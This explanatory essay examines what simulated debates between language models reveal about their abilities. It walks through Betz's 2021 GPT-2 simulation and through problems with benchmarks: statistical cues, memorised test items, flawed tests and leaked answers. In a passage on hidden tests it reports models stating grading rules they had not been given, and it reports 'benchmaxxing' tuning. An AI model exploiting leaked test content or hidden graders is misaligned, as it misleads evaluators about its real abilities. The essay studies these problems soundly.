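# What simulated debates between language models show about their cognitive capacities

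## What is a simulated debate between language models, and what was it meant to show?

A simulated debate is an exchange of arguments in which every participant is a computer program built around a language model. Most researchers who run such debates hope that the models will improve their answers by criticising one another's. This research has grown fast. Of the 141 studies that Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, 14 were from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though their search stopped in July of that year. They found no agreed definition of a debate. Some researchers require the participants to reach a common answer, some don't, and some add a judge. The review counted an exchange as a debate if at least two AI agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and a single model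 criticising its own draft.

In 2021, the philosopher Gregor Betz used simulated debate between language models to study how opinions shift in a group on a question with no established correct answer. He also suggested that a good simulated debate would be evidence about the model behind it. Assessing that suggestion requires understanding how a program that predicts words can take part in a debate.

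### From predicted words to a conversation

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the fragment "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To make such a program write, one draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and draws again. Computer scientists call this sampling. (Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

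A chatbot produces all its text through this loop. An answer is the likely continuation of a question because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Developers now strengthen this tendency by training models further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. GPT-2, the model Betz used, had no such extra training and continued whatever text it was given.

Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each word, and the program divides all the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before it turns them into probabilities:

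$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a made-up vocabulary of four words:

| Next word | Raw score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a very low temperature, the model picks the most probable word nearly every time, and the text tends to become generic and repetitive. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, so odd words appear and sentences lose coherence. Another common setting, top-p, excludes the least probable words before the model picks one. The same agents with the same starting text will therefore usually produce a different debate on each run, and how different depends partly on the settings the experimenter chose.

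A conversation also needs memory, which a language model doesn't have. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the model as a function: a prompt goes in, an answer comes out, and nothing stays behind for the next call. So somebody has to write ordinary program code that keeps the record and pastes the relevant part of it into each new prompt. They call this code the harness; another name for it is the scaffold. The scaffold decides who speaks and what each speaker gets to see. It can also call one and the same model in several roles, with one prompt for the advocate and another for the opponent. An agent in a simulated debate is the combination of a model with a role, some memory and a turn to speak. (In current usage an "agent" is often a model that can also call other programs, such as a search engine. A debater can do without that.)

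Suppose the topic is whether a town should close its main street to cars, and the scaffold runs two agents, A in favour and B against. The first prompt contains the topic and an instruction to argue for closure. The model writes that closing the street would make the walk to school safer, and the scaffold stores the sentence. The scaffold then sends the same model the topic, an instruction to argue against closure, and A's sentence. The model replies that the cars would move to Mill Lane, where the school gate is. The third prompt contains the topic, A's instruction and both earlier turns. The model now writes that B's worry is fair and that the town should close the main street only if it also slows traffic on Mill Lane.

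Three calls to one model, each with a different prompt, produced the transcript, in which A seems to have listened, noticed a problem and conceded a point. Only some stored text from A persisted between the first call and the third. If the scaffold had left B's objection out of the third prompt, A would have had nothing to answer. Still, the third turn fits the objection, and asking for slower traffic on Mill Lane is a sensible reply. What, if anything, does that show about the model?

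### What Betz proposed

In *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, Betz (2021) built a tool for social epistemology, roughly the study of how people form beliefs in groups. Earlier simulations in that field represent arguments mathematically, for instance as entries in a list of pros and cons. Betz used English sentences instead and had GPT-2 process them.

He gives five motives for doing this, and four of them are about the study of argument. Researchers can use a simulation in English to check whether results from the symbolic models hold up. The simulation can include things that symbols capture badly, such as metaphor or a newly invented argument. The modeller doesn't first have to settle contested theoretical questions, such as whether separate reasons simply add up. Researchers can also compare the output directly with records of real conversations.

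The fifth motive is about the language models themselves. Their scores on standard tests had risen sharply, but researchers had traced some of the gains to superficial cues in the test data, and many suspected that large models had memorised test material from the internet. Betz suggested a different kind of evidence. He wrote that the models' ability to carry on a "self-sustaining, sensible conversation about a topic" in which the agents "reasonably adjust their opinions" may be "further evidence for the cognitive potential, if not capacities" of such models.

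That sentence is carefully worded. "Further" makes the debate one piece of evidence among others, and "potential, if not capacities" commits Betz only to potential while leaving open whether there are capacities too. In his closing section, he makes a somewhat stronger claim. He still stresses that the work only *might* have repercussions for AI, but he takes the result to suggest that GPT-2 "possesses minimal argumentative capabilities" and can "process and respond to reasons in a sensible way". Otherwise, he writes, the success of the simulation "would be a miracle". In the journal version (2022), this phrase became "quite miraculous and unexplainable".

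So the introduction offers evidence of a potential, while the conclusion attributes a minimal capability. Betz's argument from the debate to the capability is the remark about the miracle, which is an inference to the best explanation. Something surprising happened, an ability of the model would explain it, and no other available explanation seems to work.

### Four claims that can fail separately

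Betz's proposal treats several claims as one, though they need different experiments. The table pairs each claim with a way it could be false and the question that tests it.

| Claim | How it could fail | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation sustains itself | Left alone, the agents start repeating themselves or wander off the topic | How long can models keep a sensible conversation going on their own? |
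| The conversation is sensible | The turns are fluent but ignore or contradict one another | The same question, together with: Does arguing persuasively require understanding the argument? |
| Opinions change in response to reasons | The agents never move, or they move for some other cause, such as the pull of a majority | Do the agents change their minds because of what the others say? A further check is: Does debate lead models to better answers? |
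| The best explanation is an ability of the model | Something other than reasoning would have produced an equally good debate | Could a good debate come about without reasoning? |

Betz joined "self-sustaining" to "sensible", so the agents have to keep producing worthwhile turns with no human supplying fresh material. Without "sensible", the claim would be almost trivial, because a program that calls the model in a loop will run until someone stops it, and the model can always generate another word. Because the two properties are joined in this way, a single line of experiments can test both.

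An agent is responsive to reasons if the content of an argument moves its stance in the direction the argument supports. In the street example, A moved towards B after B's objection, as a responsive agent would, but a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the objection's content caused the change. A might have softened on its second turn whatever B had written, or any sentence of disagreement, even a silly one, might have had the same effect. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs a control condition, such as the "sealed monologues" in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), in which an agent sees only its own past turns. The design also includes private measurements of each agent's stance.

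The claim about the best explanation is harder still to establish, since it concerns what produces the debate. Betz credits the *language model* with the ability, but he observed a model inside a scaffold, as he acknowledges when he describes the ability as "mediated via" the agents. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this as a general problem of deciding what has the ability. They cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which agents that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once the set-up included explicit steps for reasoning and checking. They also compare a model's external storage to a notebook, which on some philosophical views is part of its owner's thinking if the owner relies on it enough. On such a view, one could credit the whole system with the debate. That would still be a finding, but a different one from Betz's, and it would leave open how much the scaffold had contributed.

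### Capacity, performance and the wider questions

Even if a debate goes well on all these counts, it is only one debate. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 between knowledge of a language and its use. A single success or failure may be a poor guide to competence. For example, a child may fail a test of whether she can track other people's beliefs because she didn't understand the wording of the question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a similar example for models, using the word "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so trouble with its individual letters is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking.

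Success can also be misleading evidence of competence. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a family of ordering problems whose difficulty the experimenter can keep raising. Strong models did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity but failed the paper's criterion for competence across the family. A better score may therefore mean only that a model succeeds over a wider range of complexity.

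Debates call for the same caution. Each transcript is one sample from many possible ones, so a single impressive exchange is weak evidence of what the model usually does. Betz reduced this problem by running many debates, but all of them were about drug legalisation. A model that can handle reasons should also be able to do so when the topic, the wording of the prompt or the temperature changes. Betz's phrase "cognitive potential" seems about right for what the debates show, since the models have not yet passed such tests.

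Betz's conclusion is also limited to processing reasons, meaning that an argument changes a model's stance and next contribution in a way that makes sense given that argument. Betz does not claim that GPT-2 understood what drugs are, held beliefs about them as a person does, or was conscious of anything. John Searle held in 1980 that correct symbol manipulation is never enough for understanding. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, researchers in language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. Someone who agrees with Searle could accept everything Betz concludes and still deny that GPT-2 understood any language.

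Debates between agents might one day help show whether language models understand language, but hardly anyone has used them that way. In their October 2026 overview, van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioural evidence on linguistic understanding as extensive for language models on their own, but list "None" for agents studied in interaction.

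## Why can a high benchmark score say little about ability?

Betz wanted to supplement the scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A model can score well on a benchmark without having the skill it was designed to test. The questions may contain a statistical cue, a surface feature such as the word "not" that happens to predict the right answer. The model's training text may also have included the questions and answers, a problem called contamination, so that the score partly reflects memory.

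### A test of argument that required no argument

Of the tests that contain statistical cues, the one closest to debate measures whether a program can follow an argument. Ivan Habernal and colleagues presented it in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), using about 2,000 real arguments from the comments under news articles. Each argument has a claim and a reason, but people usually leave out the warrant, the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. If someone says "it's raining, so take an umbrella", the warrant is that getting wet is bad. The program has to choose the warrant that fits from two candidates. The wrong one, called the alternative, would make the same reason support the opposite claim. If getting wet were good, rain would be a reason to leave the umbrella at home.

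In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason given is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would leave people no real choice and suggest that Google is a harmful monopoly. Solving this by reasoning requires knowing that Google is a search engine and having some idea of how consumer choice bears on monopoly.

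Guessing on this task gives a score of 50%, and only one entry in a 2018 competition scored above 60%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. After further training on 1,210 of the task's own examples, its best run scored 77%. People with no training in the task averaged 80%. BERT's score surprised Niven and Kao because nobody had given it the knowledge about the world that the task seems to need.

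They therefore looked for cues in the warrants. A cue is only usable on items where it appears in one warrant and not in the other. Call the number of such items $\alpha$, and let $n$ be the number of items in total. The cue's coverage is the share of items where it is usable, and its productivity is how often it then points to the right answer:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\alpha}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{productivity} = \frac{\text{usable items where the warrant with the cue is correct}}{\alpha}$$

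With two options, a cue with productivity above 50% does better than guessing. The strongest single-word cue was "not". Across the whole dataset, it was usable on 64% of the items, and on those items the warrant containing it was correct 61% of the time. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the expected score of a program that picks the warrant with "not" wherever it can and otherwise guesses at random.

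| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Expected score from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Validation items | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test items | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All items | 61% | 64% | 57% |

So "not" can't explain the 77% score by itself, least of all on the test items. But there were many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not", and a model that learns from examples can combine them. To find out how well BERT could score with such combinations, Niven and Kao trained and tested it on the two warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Nobody can tell which warrant fits an argument they haven't seen, yet BERT's best run still scored 71%.

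BERT's best run scored four points higher than with warrants alone when it was also given the reason, and two points higher when it was also given the claim. Niven and Kao add these gains to account for the remaining six points of BERT's 77%. This sum is rather loose because it combines the best runs of separate experiments. In the median run, adding the reason lowered the score from 67.5% to 57.4%.

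Niven and Kao's second experiment is more convincing. The alternative warrant supports the opposite claim by design, so negating the claim swaps the right and wrong answers. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google". Niven and Kao added a negated copy of every item, so that each word in the warrants appeared equally often in right and wrong answers and no word in a warrant could reveal which was right. BERT's accuracy fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

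They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but the result doesn't support a claim that strong. A program that looks only at the words of the warrants will pick the same warrant in both copies of an item, so it will get one right and one wrong. It would score 50% even if it could follow the argument well when there was no cue. Reliance on a cue also hid a skill in one experiment in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026). Researchers trained the Chinese model Qwen3 on science questions that came with a fully reliable cue to the answer. When the cue later pointed to a wrong answer, Qwen3 got 2.8% of the questions right, and when there was no cue it got 86% right.

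### Later models on the same test

It seems unlikely that BERT and its contemporaries had a hidden skill. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested several models on the corrected items without training them on the task, so the models could not learn to use "not" as a cue to the answer. For each item they wrote out the argument twice, once with each warrant, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. BERT's larger version chose correctly 51.7% of the time. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 59.9%, compared with 90.9% for people.

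GPT-2, the model behind Betz's debaters, scored 52.7% at the larger of the two sizes that Zhou and colleagues tested. This test is crude, since the two texts differ by only a few words and a model might detect a bad argument without assigning it a low probability. Still, the researchers saw the same weakness when they changed a few words of a test item so that the right answer flipped: the models tended to give the same answer as before. Betz and his colleagues had already encountered the problem in *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020), where training GPT-2 on artificial, logically valid arguments made no difference to its score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task.

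GPT-2 showed little or no ability to choose the right warrant from two, yet a year later Betz credited it with a minimal ability to process reasons. These conclusions aren't strictly inconsistent, since responding to a reason may take less ability than identifying its unstated assumption. But most of the evidence for Betz's conclusion had to come from the debates.

Recent models do far better on the original test. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks from earlier research on argument, including this one. Performance on this task was measured by F1, which is close to the share of correct answers when there are two possible answers and both are equally common. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.87 with only an instruction and 0.91 with four solved examples, and Qwen3-32b scored 0.85 and 0.88.

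The old cues are unlikely to explain these results. Nobody trained the models on this task for the experiment, and the word "not" is a nearly useless cue on the test items. Memorization is harder to rule out, because the items have been public for years. Testing the models on the corrected version would help rule out the cues altogether, but there seem to be no published scores on it for the models of 2025 and 2026.

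Ajjour and colleagues also found that a score can fall for reasons unrelated to argument. When they asked Llama-3.3-70b to think step by step, its score on the same task dropped from 0.87 to 0.55. They report that this model sometimes ignored the required answer format under such prompts, and that Qwen3-32b ran out of space before answering in 78% of the argument-reasoning items. Where their program found no answer, it filled in a random one. As with the earlier distinction between competence and performance, a low score here can understate the model's competence. The weakness looks more real on other tasks, such as sorting bad arguments into 13 kinds of fallacy, where Llama's best score was 0.51.

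### Memorised test questions

By late 2026, researchers had found some models reciting test questions from memory. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined base models, which are language models before their developers train them to follow instructions. They gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A base model will go on to write more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers compared these with the rest of the benchmark and counted an item as leaked only if the model had written out the complete question, all its options and the official answer.

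Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, along with the official solutions. After solving one problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including a typo ("examble") from the original. The typo is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the benchmark's text. The model also recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

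Qin and colleagues then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE goes from first to last. The method is harsh, though, because it gives a model no credit for an item it could have solved without having seen it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%, which looks like a collapse. But with 80% of the items leaked, only about 20% remained on which it could score, and it got roughly 86% of those right. The 17% is therefore the part of the score that is free of *detected* leaks, and it says almost nothing about how ERNIE would do on new mathematics problems. (The 86%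 doesn't settle that either. A model may have memorised an item that it never happened to recite, and the researchers are clear that finding no leak doesn't prove the training data clean.)

A better way to find out is to change the problems. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 89 tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

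The drop on DeepSWE is more striking because its makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, according to *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks. Qin and colleagues read the drop as a sign of what they call benchmaxxing, in which a developer tunes a model to a benchmark's style of task without the test items entering the training data. That may explain part of the drop, but the alterations may also have made some tasks harder for any programmer. One could check this by giving both versions to a model with no special familiarity with DeepSWE. Both models still solved more than three-fifths of the altered tasks, which they could not have done by repeating answers to the originals.

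There are also signs that some models have information about the contents of hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared nowhere in its instructions in 23% of its attempts at a set of computer tasks, while the previous Kimi model never did. When Qin and colleagues repeated this on 63 tasks, they found possible examples of such rules in nine tasks with the new model and in one with the old. An automatic judge did the counting, and some cases are stronger evidence than others. In one, the model was asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so the model could have learned them there, which makes this weaker evidence than a copied typo would be.

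### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Contamination raises benchmark scores, badly made tests can lower them, and both problems can affect the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its change has to pass tests it isn't given. Developers used the score as a standard measure of progress until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in 2024, stopped using it.

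OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) treats the two faults separately. To assess the flawed tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were not in the description. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if its author named the function something else. Other tests checked for additional features nobody had requested.

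The reviewers only looked at problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The research group Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

To test for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the official repair and could have given the answers away, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the worst cases, then reviewed by hand the ones it published.

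The two faults can also combine. If a test requires something the description leaves out, a model that has seen the official fix has an advantage over an equally able one that hasn't. For example, one problem requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which its description doesn't specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

These scores also depend partly on the program around the model, as the quality of a debate does. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark, along with the working environment and the limits on text length, and found that models performed significantly better.

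Old benchmarks are slow to disappear. In October 2026, *TestJack* still described SWE-bench Verified as the de facto standard for coding agents. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail with checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### What survives without the leaks

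None of this shows that high scores are generally uninformative about ability. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only about 1.5 and 1.3 points when Qin and colleagues marked their leaked items wrong. There is also evidence that contamination rarely changes how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 models on original test items and on paraphrases of them. A model that had memorised the original wording instead of learning the skill should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

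They tested their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, and found that scores were inflated by about 19 percentage points on average. They found no inflation in models trained only on legitimate practice material. Paraphrasing can also make items harder for every model. On one benchmark, clean models, which hadn't been trained on the test items, scored about 21 points lower on the new wording, so they had to subtract a clean model's drop before attributing the rest to memorization. Results on MaxxBench's altered tasks call for the same caution, because the alterations may also make the tasks harder.

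This is consistent with ERNIE's fall from first to last, because rankings hold up when contamination affects all the models about equally, and ERNIE had recited far more than its rivals. Marking leaked items wrong is also a much harsher correction than rewording them. The 47 models belong to an older generation that includes Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, so they can't show whether contamination is still about equal across the newest models.

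Even a stable ranking is of limited use for Betz's purposes, because he wanted to know whether a model has an ability at all. If every model's score is inflated by the same amount, we still know which model is better, but we may be wrong about what any of them can do.

A finding in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) helps the case for debate. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. At about 100 copies, the scores jumped close to the maximum. The scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had learned the text of the solutions and no mathematics.

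This recall was fragile, however. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little contamination. Each randomly drawn word can differ from the memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen somewhere in a longer solution. At 316 copies and temperature 1, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on short solutions and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

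These models were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over. Word-for-word recall should be much less of a problem in a debate than on a multiple-choice test, because a debate is long, its wording usually involves some randomness, and each turn has to follow a text that probably never existed before. But GPT-2's training text almost certainly contained people arguing about drugs, and a model can recombine their stock arguments without reciting anybody.

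Finally, models succeed at problems whose answers they can't have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested them on private code licensed from companies. Neither the code nor the solutions were on the public internet. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. That percentage is rough, because there were only ten tasks and Specific Labs designed the benchmark itself, but memorised answers can't explain it.

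New and harder tasks can also separate models that scored similarly on an older test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists six models that scored between 47% and 55% on an earlier version of its coding benchmark. On the new version, they range from 24% to 46%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, so the change in scores doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had tuned a model to the old one. But similar scores on a familiar test aren't good evidence that models are equally able.

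### Right once and right every time

Even a fair and uncontaminated test can overstate a model's ability if each model gets one try, or if a single success in many tries counts as a pass. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from researchers at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar questions. The 18 models tested almost always got a question right at least once in several tries. They were much less consistent, and a model that had answered correctly could still fail when the researchers repeated the question or changed it slightly.

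Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four questions in a family right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. A lower consistency score therefore need not indicate any defect beyond the occasional mistakes already counted in the single-try score. The mistakes were also concentrated in visual perception, which plays no part in a written debate.

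If each turn had a 97% chance of being sensible, a 20-turn debate would finish without a lapse only about 54% of the time. A long conversation tests whether a model can stay sensible over many turns, which short questions hardly do, and this is a point in favour of Betz's idea. But a researcher who publishes the best of several transcripts is likely to make the model look more reliable than it is.

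### Removing what the skill would need

The warrants-only experiment is a partial-input control, a test that removes information a skilled solver would need and checks whether the score drops. If the score stays high, the score on the full input is not good evidence of the skill. The studies of rewording and alteration instead keep the information a skilled solver needs and remove what a shortcut needs, such as the familiar wording. A skilled solver should then do about as well as before.

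The two kinds of control work best together, because neither is conclusive alone. A model that fails without the claim and the reason must be using them somehow, but it might be matching words between the claim and the warrant. When Niven and Kao also trained models on the negated items, the models did better than chance by exploiting combinations of words across claims and warrants. A model that fails on altered items may have the skill but find the alterations hard. Experimenters can also cancel only the cues and leaks that somebody has thought of.

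Debates need the same treatment. Betz's measure of an agent's opinion could itself be affected by cue words. To respond to each other, the agents need to know what the others have said. The sealed monologue removes that information, so any shift in stance that still occurs can't be a response to the other side's reasons.

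## How did the 2021 simulation work, and what happened in it?

Betz mainly wanted to check earlier results about polarisation, so he changed older models only where using a language model required it. Much of what his agents do comes from those models, and less of it comes from GPT-2 than one might expect.

### The models Betz copied

Sociologists had often explained polarisation by assuming that people move their opinions away from those of people they dislike. Mäs and Flache thought the evidence for this was inconclusive, and built a model without that assumption in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (2013). Their agents exchange arguments, mostly with agents who lean the same way, a tendency called homophily. These exchanges mainly give an agent more arguments for the side it already favours, so a group can split into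 two camps even if no agent is trying to differ from the others. Mäs and Flache also ran a discussion experiment with 96 people and found that exchanging arguments can have this effect.

The agents exchange arguments without judging their quality. *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2018) uses a simple version of this exchange. The program picks a sender and a receiver at random, and the receiver adopts the sender's argument if their attitudes are similar enough.

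Daniel Singer and colleagues built a model in 2019 to show that even rational agents can polarise if their memory is limited. According to Penn Today's *polarization can happen even when rational people listen each other*, agents that remembered everything and listened to everybody did not polarise. Agents that forgot reasons at random or forgot the least important ones first did not polarise either. Agents did polarise when they preferred to forget reasons that fitted badly with their current view.

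Betz's third model contains no arguments. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (2002), an opinion is a number, and each agent moves to the average of the opinions already close to its own.

### How an agent gets its posts

Each run of Betz's simulation has 20 agents and lasts 150 steps. An agent's only memory is its "perspective", a list of up to eight posts of fewer than 70 words each. Agents have no assigned side and no record of their earlier opinions. Betz identifies the model only as GPT-2 in his article, but the script on his code page, *ada simulation*, runs GPT-2 XL, the largest version.

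People wrote only the first posts, which Betz took from Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments in a tree of pros and cons. He collected 660 short arguments about legalising drugs, about two-thirds of which (442) favoured legalisation. His program added an explicit verdict to half of the posts, such as "So, legalization of drugs is a pretty good idea."

At every step, the program goes through the agents one by one. It identifies the agent's peers, removes one post from the agent's perspective, or two if the agent can also write posts, and fills the gap with posts from the peers' perspectives. An agent that can write has a 0.2 chance of composing a new post at each step. The program always adds this post to the writer's perspective at the next step, and other agents can pick it up from there. Finally, the program measures the agent's opinion.

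Betz set the probability that an agent writes at a given step to 0.2 because the conversations became extremely noisy when every agent wrote at every step. Even at that rate, 20 agents produce about four posts per step and about 600 in a run. A writing agent loses two of the eight posts in its perspective at each step, so its whole perspective can be replaced in four steps.

To get a new post, the program sends GPT-2 a prompt that begins "Let's discuss legalization of drugs!" and then lists the agent's posts. The prompt continues with the sentence "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here." The last line mentions legalisation again and ends with "I'd just add the following thought:". GPT-2 only continues text, so the prompt has to break off where an argument would naturally follow.

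### How the program measures an opinion

The program measures an agent's opinion without asking for it. It uses nearly the same prompt with a different ending, "And therefore, all in all," and calculates how probable certain fixed claims would be as the next words. Betz's examples of these claims are "All drugs should be legal" and "Decriminalize drugs!" for the pro side, and "No drugs should be legal" and "Drugs should be illegal" for the con side.

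The calculation uses perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is for a language model, averaged per word. Let $w$ be a claim of $l$ words, $v$ the prompt before it, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to the claim's $i$-th word after everything that precedes it. Then

$$\text{PPL}(w \mid v) = \sqrt[l]{\prod_{i=1}^{l} \frac{1}{p_i}}$$

Suppose a claim has three words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.04. The product of these probabilities is 0.001, its inverse is 1,000, and the cube root of 1,000 is 10. A perplexity of 10 means the claim is as improbable as if each word had a one-in-ten chance.

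The program averages the perplexities of the pro claims and those of the con claims, and computes the opinion from the two averages:

$$\text{opinion} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{con}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{pro}} + \text{PPL}_{\text{con}}}$$

The con claims' average perplexity is the numerator because a high perplexity means a low probability. If the pro claims have an average perplexity of 10 and the con claims 15, the opinion is 15/25 = 0.6, which leans towards legalisation. Values near 1 are strongly pro and values near 0 are strongly con.

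Perplexity is an average per word, so an opinion of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model gives the pro side a probability of 60%. If there were one claim of five words on each side, the pro claim as a whole would be $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ times as probable as the con claim. An opinion of 0.5 isn't necessarily neutral either, because GPT-2 may give one side's wording a higher probability before it has any posts to go on. Betz doesn't report the opinion of an agent with an empty perspective.

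Betz also uses these two averages to check whether the agents are still talking about drugs. If both kinds of claim become very improbable, the conversation has probably moved to something else. The mean of the two averages, which Betz calls pertinence, is 12.5 in the example. He treats values above 20 as a sign that the topic has changed.

Betz's preprint and the journal version report the same results. The journal version adds a sample prompt and possible explanations of the results, with a warning that a full explanation would need closer analysis. It also corrects the perplexity formula, where the preprint uses the length of the prompt instead of the length of the claim as the degree of the root. With a prompt of 300 words and claims of five words, the preprint's formula would turn perplexities of 10 and 15 into about 1.04 and 1.05, and an opinion of 0.6 into 0.502, so every agent would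 have looked undecided. The preprint reports opinions from 0.4 to 0.8, so the mistake was almost certainly in the text and not in the program.

### Twelve versions of the simulation

Betz varied the rule for updating a perspective and the kind of agent. The updating rules correspond to the older models, except for the random rule, which serves as a baseline.

| Rule | Where new posts come from | Which posts the program picks |
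|---|---|---|
| Random | Any agent | Random ones |
| Bounded confidence | Agents whose opinion is less than 0.04 away | Random ones |
| Confirmation bias | Any agent | Preferably ones that reinforce the agent's opinion |
| Homophily | One agent, usually with a very similar opinion | Random ones |

Under homophily, the chance of choosing a given partner is proportional to $(1-d)^{50}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two opinions. Because the exponent is so large, a partner whose opinion differs by 0.01 is about 117 times as likely to be chosen as one whose opinion differs by 0.1.

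Confirmation bias works differently because the program has to evaluate the posts themselves. It randomly draws as many posts as it needs and tests each by adding it to the agent's perspective and measuring the agent's opinion again. A post counts as confirming if the new opinion is on the same side of the agent's starting opinion as the current one. If every post in the draw is confirming, the agent gets them all. Otherwise the program draws the same number of posts again and keeps the most strongly confirming ones from both draws. Betz calls this the "lazy" version, since testing every available post would have taken too much computing.

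This is the only rule under which a post's content affects whether an agent adopts it. Under the other three, agents adopt posts without checking what they say, much as in Banisch and Olbrich's model.

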